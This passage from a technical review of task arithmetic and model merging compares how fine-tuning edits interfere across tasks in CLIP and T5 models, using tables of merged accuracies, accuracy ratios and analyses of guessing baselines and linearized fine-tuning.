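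This separation came mainly from the penalty, while distillation did the most to make the student linear. The researchers also measured how much each component contributed to the final results. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | ViT-B/32, addition | ViT-L/14, addition | T5-Base, addition | ViT-B/32, subtraction (lower is better) | ViT-L/14, subtraction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
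| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Distillation only | 81.1 | 89.6 | 78.5 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| Curvature penalty only | 84.2 | 91.7 | 78.9 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| Both (DELTA) | 88.3 | 92.7 | 82.4 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

Sommariva and colleagues conclude that localization is the most critical condition for task arithmetic. This fits the addition results for images, where the penalty alone gave most of the improvement. In subtraction, however, distillation alone removed more of the target skill than the penalty alone, which did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on ViT-L/14. Linearity probably matters more in subtraction because training optimizes the model only for adding the vector. Subtraction moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the output is sure to change in the opposite way only if the model is close to linear.

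On T5, the penalty and distillation each helped little alone, but together they added 4.2 points. This may be because distillation makes the network nearly linear, and the penalty is accurate only for nearly linear networks.

#### A preliminary test on a text generator

Sommariva and colleagues also tried distillation on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, to fine-tune one copy to give more helpful answers and another to give more concise ones. They added the helpfulness vector at full strength and varied the strength of the conciseness vector from 0 to 5.

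A separate model scored the answers. By these scores, the distilled models traded off helpfulness against length nearly as well as the linearized models, and took less computation to run. A second test measured how often the models ranked response pairs correctly. The distilled models did better than ordinary fine-tuned models and slightly worse than linearized ones.

This experiment measures how well two edits combine, but it does not test localization. Both edits are supposed to affect the answer to every question, so neither has inputs that it should leave unchanged. The researchers also left out the curvature penalty, the component that improved localization the most in CLIP.

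### Simpler restrictions on training

Some methods use no information about other tasks and simply restrict how the weights can change.

Attention-only fine-tuning trains four weight matrices in each attention layer and freezes everything else. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* reports that networks trained this way behave more linearly than fully fine-tuned ones, and that merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 rises from 70.0% to 78.4%. Three other teams got between 78.1% and 78.2%. The method is also faster. It took about 10 minutes to train 64 million of a language model's 222 million weights, compared with 18 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 41 for linearized fine-tuning.

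It is less clear that attention explains the improvement. When the researchers also trained the other large layers and all the biases, ViT-B/32 still reached 77.8%. That setup trains nearly as many weights as full fine-tuning but scores almost eight points higher, so much of the benefit may come from freezing the few remaining parts. The edits are also not robust at full strength. In the tests by Sommariva and colleagues, adding all eight vectors with α = 1 gave 22.5% accuracy, below the 32.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

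The language results conflict. In the original paper, merging seven tasks in Flan-T5-Base, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, gave an average of 85.3% with attention-only training and 73.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. But for the standard T5-Base on six language inference datasets, attention-only training lowered merged accuracy by 2.8 points in Porrello and colleagues' tests and by 1.5 points in Sommariva and colleagues' tests.

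L-LoRA linearizes only the adapters used in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which are small trainable corrections added to selected layers while the pre-trained weights stay frozen. In *Parameter Efficient Multi-Task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2024) merged the task vectors for every combination of two or more of seven tasks and tested each merged model on all seven. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the average normalized score was 0.77 with L-LoRA, 0.64 with standard LoRA and 0.69 with full fine-tuning. For Flan-T5-Base, the scores were 0.26, 0.21 and 0.32, so L-LoRA scored higher than standard LoRA but lower than full fine-tuning. These scores are low partly because they include tasks whose vectors were not in the merged model.

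OrthoReg constrains the internal structure of each task vector. Liu and colleagues base it on what they call task-feature specialization, the ideal case described earlier, in which each task uses its own features. They argue that in such a model, weight-matrix columns belonging to different tasks are perpendicular. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the angles between columns cluster around 90 degrees. This alone is weak evidence of specialization, because random directions in 768 dimensions are usually within about four degrees of perpendicular.

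Since nobody can impose specialization directly, OrthoReg adds a penalty that encourages perpendicular columns in the weight changes:

sum over layers of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

Here ΔW is a layer's part of the task vector and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1. This does not guarantee that two tasks' vectors are perpendicular. If both tasks changed a layer by I, the penalty would be zero for each, even though the changes would be identical. Liu and colleagues argue that the vectors statistically tend to become perpendicular, and in their experiments on ViT-B/16 they did.

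Adding OrthoReg to ordinary fine-tuning on ViT-B/32 raised normalized accuracy from 77.6% to 93.9%, but raised average accuracy only from 70.3% to 73.4%. Dividing average by normalized accuracy again gives a rough estimate of the separate models' accuracy, which fell from about 91% to 78%. Much of the apparent reduction in interference therefore comes from the separate models being less accurate. On ViT-L/14, OrthoReg reached a normalized accuracy of 100.1%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as almost no interference, but by the same estimate the separate models lost about six points. Combining OrthoReg with attention-only training produced better merged models, with average accuracies of 80.9% on ViT-B/32 and 90.4% on ViT-L/14.

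### How the methods compare

The table shows how many percentage points of merged accuracy each method gained over ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiment, using the best α. The vision results use ViT-B/32 with eight tasks. The language results use T5-Base, except that *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* used Flan-T5-Base. Teams also used different sets of language tasks, so the language gains are directly comparable only when the same team measured them.

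In the tests by Sommariva and colleagues, the three methods that used information about other data gained at least 12 points on images, while the others gained about five. For language, only those three improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | Needed from outside the target task | Cost of running the model | Vision gain | Language gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized fine-tuning | nothing | 2 to 3 times ordinary | +5.4 | −1.8 | Sommariva and colleagues |
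| TaLoS | nothing, apart from choosing the sparsity | ordinary | +8.4 | +1.7 | Iurada and colleagues |
| TaLoS, rerun | as above | ordinary | +4.4 | −1.5 | Sommariva and colleagues |
| Attention-only | nothing | ordinary | +8.4 | +12.1 | *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* |
| Attention-only, rerun | nothing | ordinary | +4.7 | −1.5 | Sommariva and colleagues |
| L-LoRA | nothing | small extra cost for the adapters | +6.8 | −5.4 | Iurada and colleagues |
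| OrthoReg | nothing | ordinary | +3.1 | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Drift penalty | inputs from the other tasks | 2 to 3 times ordinary | +12.1 | +4.3 | Sommariva and colleagues |
| Curvature penalty | statistics from the other tasks | 2 to 3 times ordinary | +12.6 | +1.3 | Sommariva and colleagues |
| DELTA | one general dataset | ordinary | +14.8 | +4.2 | Sommariva and colleagues |

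## Why did the same test show interference in vision models but not in language models?

Iurada and colleagues ran the accuracy-ratio test on two small models, CLIP's ViT-B/32 and T5-Small. They fine-tuned both models on every task with five methods, then tested each fine-tuned model on all the other tasks. A ratio of 1 means accuracy on another task did not change. The methods were ordinary fine-tuning, linearized fine-tuning, L-LoRA, TaLoS and LoTA. TaLoS and LoTA both train only a small share of the weights, but LoTA selects weights that are specific to the task, while TaLoS selects weights that matter little to any task.

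Averaging the ratios in their matrices, leaving out each model's own task, gives these results:

| Method | ViT-B/32, average of 56 ratios | T5-Small, average of 42 ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| L-LoRA | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| LoTA | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| TaLoS | 1.03 | 1.00 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, 41 of CLIP's 56 ratios were below 0.9. The model trained on house numbers kept only 36% of its accuracy on satellite pictures. With TaLoS, only three ratios were below 0.9. The lowest was 0.60, for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. In T5-Small, 9 of the 42 ratios were below 0.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with one after TaLoS.

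Iurada and colleagues conclude that all methods show "natural function localization" on the text tasks, but warn that conclusions from a single domain might be misleading. Someone who tested only T5-Small might decide that edits stay localized without special methods, while someone who tested only CLIP would decide that special methods are needed.

### Merging, heatmaps and subtraction

The merging results also differ between vision and language models. Linearized fine-tuning raised the normalized accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 76.94% to 85.86%, and it helped the two larger CLIP models too. It did not consistently help T5. Normalized accuracy rose from 90.63% to 92.12% for T5-Base, but fell from 87.98% to 86.62% for T5-Small and from 85.25% to 78.95% for T5-Large. The plain accuracy of the merged T5-Large also fell, from 75.4% to 69.4%.

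Iurada and colleagues drew disentanglement heatmaps for two pairs of image tasks (Cars with RESISC45, and EuroSAT with SVHN) and two pairs of text tasks (QASC with Story Cloze, and PAWS with Winogrande). For ViT-B/32, the maps differed clearly between methods. TaLoS had the largest areas of low error, and LoTA did much worse than the other specialized methods. For T5-Small, the maps looked more alike across methods. Linearized fine-tuning and L-LoRA helped on one pair but not the other, while LoTA improved on ordinary fine-tuning and TaLoS improved on LoTA. The researchers suggest this similarity may explain why the choice of method matters less for text.

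Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues published an earlier heatmap, for a larger T5, in 2023. They fine-tuned T5-Base on QASC and on IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive. They found a notable region of low error around the pre-trained weights, as they had for CLIP, and took this as evidence that weight disentanglement is a general property of pre-trained models. The heatmap covers only one pair of tasks, and they did not show a linearized T5 for comparison. Their result is consistent with T5's edits interfering little, but it doesn't show that they interfere less than CLIP's.

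The vision and language models also differed under subtraction. With ViT-B/32, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to between 11.0% and 25.0%, depending on the method. With T5-Base, seven of the nine methods ended between 40.1% and 40.5%. Iurada and colleagues infer that it is inherently harder to remove a language task without harming the control task. But the results varied more at other model sizes. For T5-Small, they ranged from 39.6% to 55.3%, and four methods lowered accuracy by less than three points from the original 55.7%.

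### How guessing can hide a change

The text tasks have far fewer possible answers than the image tasks, so damage is harder to see. Iurada and colleagues did not make the estimates below, which are based on their accuracies and the number of options in each dataset.

Random guessing would average about 5% on the eight image tasks and 45% on the seven text tasks. The pre-trained ViT-B/32 averages 47.7%, so an edit that reduced it to guessing would give a ratio near 0.1. The pre-trained T5-Small averages 55.7%, so an edit that did the same to it would give a ratio near 0.8. On a color scale that covers both models, a T5 reduced to guessing would therefore appear less damaged than many of the CLIP models that still work.

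Partial damage is even harder to detect. Suppose an edit changes 30 of a model's 100 answers at random. On a two-option task where the model was right half the time, about 15 right answers become wrong and 15 wrong answers become right, so accuracy stays at 50% and the ratio is 1. Now suppose an edit also changes 30 of 100 answers on Cars, which has 196 classes, and the model was right 60 times. About 18 right answers become wrong, and the 12 wrong answers that change almost always become other wrong answers, so accuracy falls to 42% and the ratio is 0.7.

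Disentanglement error counts every changed answer, so changes that cancel each other out still add to it. But its usual maximum also depends on the number of options. Two unrelated models that guess evenly disagree on half of all two-option questions, 90% of ten-option questions, and more than 99% of Cars images. Summed over both tasks, their error would be about 1.97 for Cars with RESISC45 and 1.8 for EuroSAT with SVHN, compared with 1.4 for QASC with Story Cloze and 1.0 for PAWS with Winogrande. The heatmap for PAWS with Winogrande would therefore look about half as bad as the one for Cars with RESISC45, even if both edits had erased everything the models had learned.

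The error can be even lower if two models share a preference for one answer. If each picks the first option 90% of the time, regardless of the question, they disagree on only 18% of questions. They would seem almost disentangled because neither is responding to the question.

### Where T5-Small's accuracy did change

We can use the individual ratios to check whether guessing hides damage in practice. If it does, the ratios should move away from 1 on text tasks where T5 starts well away from the guessing level and stay near 1 on the rest.

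After ordinary fine-tuning of T5-Small, all 24 ratios were between 0.91 and 1.06 for QuaRTz, PAWS, Story Cloze and Winogrande, the four tasks on which T5-Base and T5-Large start within about six points of guessing. On QASC, which has eight options, the ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.39. WikiQA and WSC have two options, but the larger T5 models start above 60% on them, and some ratios were as low as 0.58 and 0.67.

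The next table shows how far the ratios were from 1 on average, in either direction, as a percentage.

| Method | ViT-B/32, all tasks | T5-Small, QASC | T5-Small, WikiQA and WSC | T5-Small, the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27 | 48 | 13 | 3 |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 15 | 46 | 11 | 3 |
| L-LoRA | 13 | 40 | 16 | 3 |
| LoTA | 83 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| TaLoS | 8 | 16 | 6 | 2 |

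On QASC, ordinary fine-tuning changed T5-Small's accuracy by a larger proportion than it changed CLIP's. Much of this change came from the model trained on Winogrande, whose QASC accuracy was 2.39 times as high as before. This was the largest side effect in the whole matrix, but it looks like good localization because the heatmap shows gains in light colors. T5-Small also lost between 19% and 40% of its QASC accuracy when trained on WSC, WikiQA or PAWS.

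On QASC, TaLoS reduced the average change from 48% to 16%, much as it reduced CLIP's from 27% to 8%. On the four tasks near the guessing level, the average change was 2% or 3% for every method, so those tasks can't be used to tell which methods limit interference better. Those four tasks account for 24 of the 42 ratios in the T5 matrix.

QASC is a single dataset with only six ratios per method, and its low starting accuracy makes the percentage changes look large. T5-Small's accuracy on QASC before fine-tuning was at most 25.6%, because the specialist scored 3.91 times as high and no model can exceed 100%. An average change of 48% is therefore about 12 percentage points. That is close to the change in ViT-B/32, where 27% of the average starting accuracy is about 13 points.

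### T5 edits on tasks outside the test bed

Yadav and colleagues tested their fine-tuned T5 models on six more datasets that none of the models had trained on. They wanted to see whether merged models generalize, but the results also show side effects of single edits.

The pre-trained T5-Base scored 65.6% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Fine-tuning on QASC raised the score to 75.0%, while fine-tuning on WikiQA lowered it to 28.1%. On COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, fine-tuning on Story Cloze raised accuracy from 43.8% to 65.6%. For T5-Large, training on PAWS raised accuracy on WiC from 28.1% to 56.2%.

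The test sets seem to have been very small. Almost all the scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 questions each, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. But the drop from 65.6% to 28.1% is a drop from 21 right answers to 9, so at least 12 of the model's 32 answers changed. The edited model may simply have started giving one of the two answers more often, but that would still mean the edit changed its output on another task's data.

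The exception is QuAIL, a reading test with four options and apparently many more questions. T5-Base scored 24.1% before fine-tuning, and all seven fine-tuned models scored between 24.3% and 25.7%. The same seven models differed by up to 47 points on WiC. If a model can't do a test before the edit, its score on that test will be very stable whatever the edit does to the model.

### What the merged models reveal

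Normalized accuracy has a similar problem because its baseline is well above zero. An unedited T5-Small would score about 75%, and an unedited ViT-B/32 would score about 52%.

A fairer measure is the share of the specialists' improvement over the pre-trained model that remains after merging. For T5-Small, dividing the merged accuracy of 65.0% by the normalized accuracy of 87.98% gives an estimated 73.9% for the specialists, which is 18.2 points above the pre-trained model. The merged model is 9.3 points above it, so 51% of the improvement remains. The same calculation for the other models, also using accuracies from Iurada and colleagues, gives the following percentages.

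| Model | Improvement kept, ordinary fine-tuning | Improvement kept, linearized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 52 | 70 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44 | 67 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69 | 77 |
| T5-Small | 51 | 46 |
| T5-Base | 73 | 77 |
| T5-Large | 64 | 49 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, T5-Small's normalized accuracy was 11 points higher than ViT-B/32's, but the two models kept almost exactly the same share of their improvement. Across all sizes, CLIP kept between 44% and 69% and T5 between 51% and 73%. These ranges overlap so much that the merging results give little reason to think T5's edits interfere less than CLIP's.

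Linearization increased the share that CLIP kept by 9 to 23 points. For T5, the change was −5 points for Small, +4 for Base and −16 for Large. The number of answer options can't easily explain this difference, because each model has the same tasks and the same guessing level with or without linearization.

The linearized T5 results also contradict full localization of T5's edits. As with CLIP, fully localized edits would have given the merged linearized models a normalized accuracy of 100%, but T5-Small reached only 86.6% and T5-Large 79.0%. This argument doesn't rely on accuracy ratios, though it applies only to the linearized versions of the models.

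On T5-Small, the merged models from TaLoS and ordinary fine-tuning had the same accuracy, 65.04%. TaLoS had a much higher normalized accuracy, 97.2%, because its specialists were weaker, averaging about 67% accuracy instead of 74%. On PAWS, for example, ordinary fine-tuning multiplied accuracy by 1.51 and TaLoS by only 1.21. Some of the extra localization that TaLoS shows on text may therefore come from its specialists learning less.

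### A control task with nothing to protect

On RTE, the control task for T5, T5-Small scores 45.7% before any edit, so the 95% rule allows a drop to 43.4%. A model that answered at random would score about 50%, so it would pass and even appear to have improved. Keeping 95% of this score is therefore almost no evidence that the edit spared other skills.

The results suggest that the minimum permitted control accuracy seldom limited the T5 edits. For ViT-B/32, every method ended within 1.5 points of the lowest permitted ImageNet accuracy. For T5, average control accuracy never fell more than 0.8 points below its starting value, for any model size or method. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the edits hardly affected RTE or the model kept giving one favored answer regardless of the question.

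The T5 models also had little skill for the edits to remove. Subtraction can lower ViT-B/32's score by about 43 points, from 47.7% to about 5%, before the model is just guessing. T5-Small can fall only about 11 points, from 55.7% to about 45%. When most methods end up with similar scores on a T5 model, as they do on T5-Base, the most likely reason is that the pre-trained model could hardly do these tasks. Testing whether language skills are inherently harder to remove would require tasks that the pre-trained model can do.

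### Why guessing does not explain everything

Accuracy can fall well below the guessing level. After subtraction with TaLoS, T5-Small averaged 39.6% and T5-Large 37.2% on the target tasks, and even ordinary fine-tuning brought all three T5 models below 45%. An edit's side effects could in principle push accuracy on other tasks below guessing too.

The test does sometimes show interference in language models. Training T5-Small on PAWS with L-LoRA reduced its accuracy on WikiQA to 0.18 times the original value. The original accuracy can't have been above 100%, so the new accuracy was at most 18% on a question with two possible answers. A model that is wrong that often must be systematically choosing the wrong answer, and the simplest way to do that is to always give the rarer one. Yadav and colleagues' T5-Large results on WSC show the same pattern. The pre-trained model scored 63.9%, and three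 different merging methods each produced a model that scored 36.1%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the pre-trained model always gave one answer and the merged models always gave the other.

An edit that strongly shifted T5's preferences between answers would therefore be visible on any dataset where one answer is more common. Such shifts are fairly rare in T5-Small, which is some evidence that its outputs are stable. However, subtracting a task's own vector is more likely to push accuracy on that task below the guessing level than a side effect on an unrelated task is. The vector comes from training the model to get the task right, so reversing it tends to favor wrong answers. Researchers also choose the subtraction strength that gives the lowest accuracy on held-out data. Neither reason applies to side effects on unrelated tasks.

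LoTA provides better evidence of a real difference. It reduced CLIP to guessing on most other tasks. On Cars, for example, six of the seven models trained on something else had a ratio of 0.01, which is what guessing among 196 classes would give. T5-Small showed no such collapse on QASC, which has enough answer options to reveal one. Its lowest LoTA ratio there was 0.86, while guessing would give about 0.5.

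Linearization also affected the two models differently. None of T5-Small's 42 ratios differed by more than 0.11 between linearized and ordinary fine-tuning, while some of ViT-B/32's differed by more than 0.5. For example, the ViT-B/32 model trained on handwritten digits kept 39% of its accuracy on satellite pictures after ordinary fine-tuning and 98% after linearized fine-tuning. On QASC, linearization barely changed T5-Small's large side effects, so scores stuck near the guessing level cannot fully explain why T5-Small's two sets of ratios were so similar. Something about the models or their training must also differ.

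### What else differed between the two experiments

Iurada and colleagues took each model's training recipe from earlier work on that model, so their results can be compared with that work but not across models.

T5's learning rate was 0.0001, ten times as high as CLIP's, and its training could run for many more steps, on larger batches. These differences are unlikely to explain why T5 showed less interference, because a higher learning rate and more steps usually move the weights further, and larger edits tend to have larger side effects. However, early stopping may have ended T5's training after relatively few steps. Yadav and colleagues, who used the same recipe, report that fine-tuning took between 15 minutes and two hours per task, but not the number of steps.

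Numerical precision could have had the opposite effect. T5 was trained in bfloat16, a format that stores numbers with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.1, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.0005 apart. If the weights were stored this way, a step of 0.0001 would round back to the old value, and training would leave many weights unchanged. Software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights to prevent this, but the paper does not specify whether its training software did.

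Interference also depends on how the models answer. CLIP's class descriptions stay fixed, so an edit can disturb another task only by changing how the encoder represents that task's images. T5 ranks the permitted answers by probability, and ordinary fine-tuning also changes the part of the network that produces those probabilities, so training on one task can make particular answer words more likely on every other task. This additional form of interference in T5 may not show up in accuracy when the answers are evenly balanced.

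Settings such as TaLoS's sparsity were also selected differently for the two kinds of model, because the selection relied on subtraction tests, which depend on the control task. With CLIP, this procedure favors settings that protect performance on ImageNet, whereas with T5 and RTE it could favor settings that remove the target skill without protecting any other.

The accuracy-ratio matrices cover only one vision model and one language model, T5-Small, which is the smallest of the three T5 models. Merging results are noticeably worse for T5-Large than for T5-Base, so the T5-Small matrix may not represent the whole family.

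### A fairer comparison

A fair test would first give both models tasks with the same number of options and similar starting accuracies. Researchers could do this for CLIP without new training by showing each fine-tuned model a picture with just two descriptions, the right class and a random wrong one, and recomputing the matrix. The ratio for pure guessing would rise from about 0.1 to at least 0.5. If CLIP's side effects then looked much milder, the number of options would explain part of the difference between the vision and language models.

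For text, the test needs tasks that the pre-trained model can already do, ideally with ten or more possible answers. Sorting news articles by topic or customer requests by purpose might work. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions would start further above chance than the original, but researchers would have to leave out any task that was in its instruction training.

The comparison should use outputs as well as accuracy. For every test question, a researcher can record the model's probability for each permitted answer before and after the edit. The share of changed answers shows whether gains and losses have canceled in the accuracy score, and the change in probabilities shows shifts too small to change an answer. Dividing the change on other tasks by the change on the edit's own task would give a figure comparable across models and would prevent an edit that taught the model nothing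 from looking well localized.

T5 also needs a better control task. The obvious candidate is filling in missing stretches of web text, which it learned to do in pre-training. The pre-trained model is good at this, the data are public, and its starting prediction error is far from what guessing would produce. The equivalent task for CLIP would be matching new pictures to their captions.

Training is harder to equalize, because a learning rate that suits one network may be wrong for another. A researcher could fine-tune both models at several learning rates and compare edits that improved their own tasks by the same amount. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the ratios vary by chance, which is especially important for small test sets such as WSC. If T5's outputs on other tasks still changed less than CLIP's under these conditions, the answer format and the guessing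 level could not explain the difference.

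## Do pre-training and the fine-tuning regime explain the difference?

The contrast between CLIP and T5 could also come from the models themselves. T5's pre-training might prepare it better for localized edits, its fine-tuning might already be almost linear, or its tasks might share more low-sensitivity parameters. Pre-training clearly matters, but the experiments that vary it use only image models. Near-linear fine-tuning fits the results for T5-Small but conflicts with those for T5-Large. The third explanation conflicts with the finding that low-sensitivity parameters overlap less in T5-Small than in CLIP.

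### Merging without pre-training

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated their addition test with image encoders that started from random weights. The table gives average accuracy on the eight image tasks, in percent.

| Encoder | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning: separate models | Ordinary fine-tuning: merged | Linearized fine-tuning: separate models | Linearized fine-tuning: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
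| ViT-B/32 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 5.5 | 27.8 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 24.7 | 4.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 5.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 24.8 | 6.1 |

The separate models learned something, but the merged ones did about as well as guessing. Heatmaps for the randomly initialized ViT-B/32 also show high disentanglement error. Without pre-training, the largest encoder learned least from ordinary fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

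The linearized results are the most informative. Neither product terms nor oversized edits can make a linearized merge fail, so the merge must fail in a random network because the network's gradients do not separate the tasks. Pre-training changes that, but it alone can't explain why CLIP and T5 differ, since both are pre-trained.

### Different kinds of pre-training

Image models trained on a fixed list of categories show that the kind of pre-training matters too. These closed-vocabulary models have no text encoder to supply new class names, so each task needs its own final classification layer, or head. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, together with a randomly initialized head for each task.

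Linearized fine-tuning raised this model's normalized accuracy from 52.2% to 66.1% but cut its average accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8%. The 52.2% and 54.9% reported for ordinary fine-tuning cannot both be right, because normalizing divides by a specialist's accuracy, which is at most 100%, so the normalized figure cannot be the lower one. The two may have been swapped, which would leave the pattern the same. The linearized edits interfered less, but the linearized specialists had learned much less, averaging roughly 63% accuracy. Linearization can therefore lower merged accuracy in an image model as well as in T5.

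A better fine-tuning procedure gave very different results for the same kind of model. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) first trained each head with the encoder frozen (linear probing), then froze the head and fine-tuned the encoder. With this procedure, a merged ImageNet ViT-B/16 reached 73.8%. Training the encoder and a random head together gave much worse results, so the procedure probably accounts for much of the improvement.

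They compared several kinds of pre-training:

- Supervised models learned the categories of ImageNet-1k or the larger ImageNet-21k.
- MAE learned to fill in hidden patches of images.
- DINO learned to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image.
- The CLIP models learned from 400 million or 2 billion captioned web images. They also received newly trained heads here, so their text encoders gave them no advantage.

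The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column is calculated from the other three and shows what share of the gain from fine-tuning the encoders remained after merging.

| Encoder | Pre-training | Trained head only | Separate fine-tuned models | Merged model | Gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 72.1 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 9 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 80.7 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 9 |
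| ViT-B | MAE, ImageNet-1k | 62.8 | 84.5 | 63.1 | 1 |
| ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet-1k | 82.2 | 90.6 | 82.2 | 0 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, 400 million images | 86.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 53 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, 2 billion images | 86.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 55 |
| ViT-L | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 80.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 26 |
| ViT-L | CLIP, 2 billion images | 90.8 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 36 |

Hazimeh and colleagues found low disentanglement error around the pre-trained weights in every model they mapped, and concluded that pre-training generally produces disentanglement. Their merging results support a weaker claim. For the supervised models and MAE, the best α was 0.05, the smallest nonzero value tested. For DINO the best α was zero, so the merged encoder was just the unedited one, and it still reached 90.9% normalized accuracy. Hazimeh and colleagues note that linear probing alone does almost as well as merging.

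At the base size, CLIP kept over half of its gain, while no other model kept more than a tenth. The amount of data doesn't explain this by itself, since the larger ImageNet or five times as many captioned images hardly changed the share kept. But CLIP differs from the others in both training method and data, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The share rose with model size for the supervised model and fell for CLIP, even though the heatmaps improved with size.

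MAE's result is evidence against the idea that T5's training method makes its edits localized. T5 learned mainly by filling in missing text, and MAE, the image model with the most similar training, kept almost none of its gain. The comparison is loose because T5 was trained on far more data and different features may be useful for text, but training a model to fill in gaps evidently doesn't guarantee localized edits.

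### What T5 saw in pre-training

Google pre-trained the original T5 on web text mixed with labeled tasks, including those in GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. SuperGLUE contains RTE, the control task for T5, and a version of WSC, one of the seven test tasks. GLUE contains QNLI and QQP, which resemble the test tasks WikiQA and PAWS. In QNLI and WikiQA, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP and PAWS, it judges whether two texts mean the same thing. Google pre-trained the later version, T5 v1.1, on web text alone.

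Iurada and colleagues identify their T5 models only by size, which suggests they used the original version. If so, pre-training covered tasks similar to at least some of the T5 test tasks, as they assume. But T5's scores of about 45% on RTE and 50% on PAWS are then surprising. The original T5 learned each labeled task with a fixed wording and fixed answer words, so it may score poorly when a test phrases the question differently, even on a task it has learned.

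Labeled tasks in pre-training could make later edits more localized, since the network has already learned many tasks without one ruining another. They could also make edits less localized, by teaching the network features that many tasks share. Fine-tuning both versions of T5 on the same tasks would help show which effect is larger.

### Do language models already fine-tune almost linearly?

If T5's ordinary fine-tuning were already nearly linear, training a linearized T5 would produce almost the same task vectors. This could explain why linearization barely changed T5-Small's accuracy ratios. It would not explain why the ratios were close to 1, since linearity does not ensure localization.

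The best-known evidence comes from *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). Malladi, Wettig and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, with only 16 or 64 training examples for each possible answer. They put each task in the fill-in-the-blank format used in RoBERTa's pre-training. To classify a film review, for instance, the model completed "It was ___" with either "great" or "terrible."

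They required three things before counting a task as nearly linear:

1. A classifier that used only the pre-trained model's gradients had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
2. Applying the ordinary task vector to the linearized model had to give at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning gave.
3. The neural tangent kernel had to change little during fine-tuning.

Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently across five random training sets. With 64 examples per answer, the gradient-based classifier scored 89.2% and fine-tuning scored 89.7% on SST-2, a set of film reviews. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier scored 65.5% and fine-tuning scored 77.3%.

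The clear exceptions were TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts for these tasks were poorly chosen. TREC involves classifying questions by type, and their prompt for it added only a colon. For MNLI and SNLI, inserting "Maybe" between two sentences often made the examples ungrammatical. Their theory predicts near-linear training when the prompt makes a task so natural that a very wide pre-trained network could already solve it, because the weights then barely need to change.

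This theory gives little reason to expect near-linear training in T5, which starts near chance accuracy on four of its seven tasks. But for RoBERTa, starting accuracy did not reliably predict how well the gradient-based classifier performed. The classifier could solve QNLI and RTE, where the pre-trained model was near chance, but did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pre-trained model was well above chance.

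The training conditions were also very different. RoBERTa was trained on between 32 and 384 examples per task, fewer than T5 processed in a single training step. For Adam, the type of optimizer usually used for language models, the theory covers only the early stage of training. Even with few examples, the optimizer and learning rate mattered. On AG News, where the task is to identify a news article's topic, RoBERTa trained with Adam did not behave linearly, although the gradients were good enough to solve the task. Malladi and colleagues think this happened because the best learning rate was large.

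Their 50% threshold for linearity was also lenient. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP and concluded that it does not fine-tune in the linear regime. A rough estimate from their averages suggests that the linearized CLIP models kept about 47% of the improvement for ViT-B/32, 54% for ViT-B/16 and 61% for ViT-L/14. On average, the two larger models would have passed the threshold used for RoBERTa, so the two papers' opposite conclusions don't show that language models are more linear than CLIP.

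#### Later tests

More recent work doesn't settle the question for T5. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, argue that near-linear fine-tuning is not automatic but that training can encourage it. They add a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A larger λ pulls the weights more strongly back toward their pre-trained values. The paper proves an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version, and measures that gap on RoBERTa-base (125 million weights) fine-tuned with LoRA.

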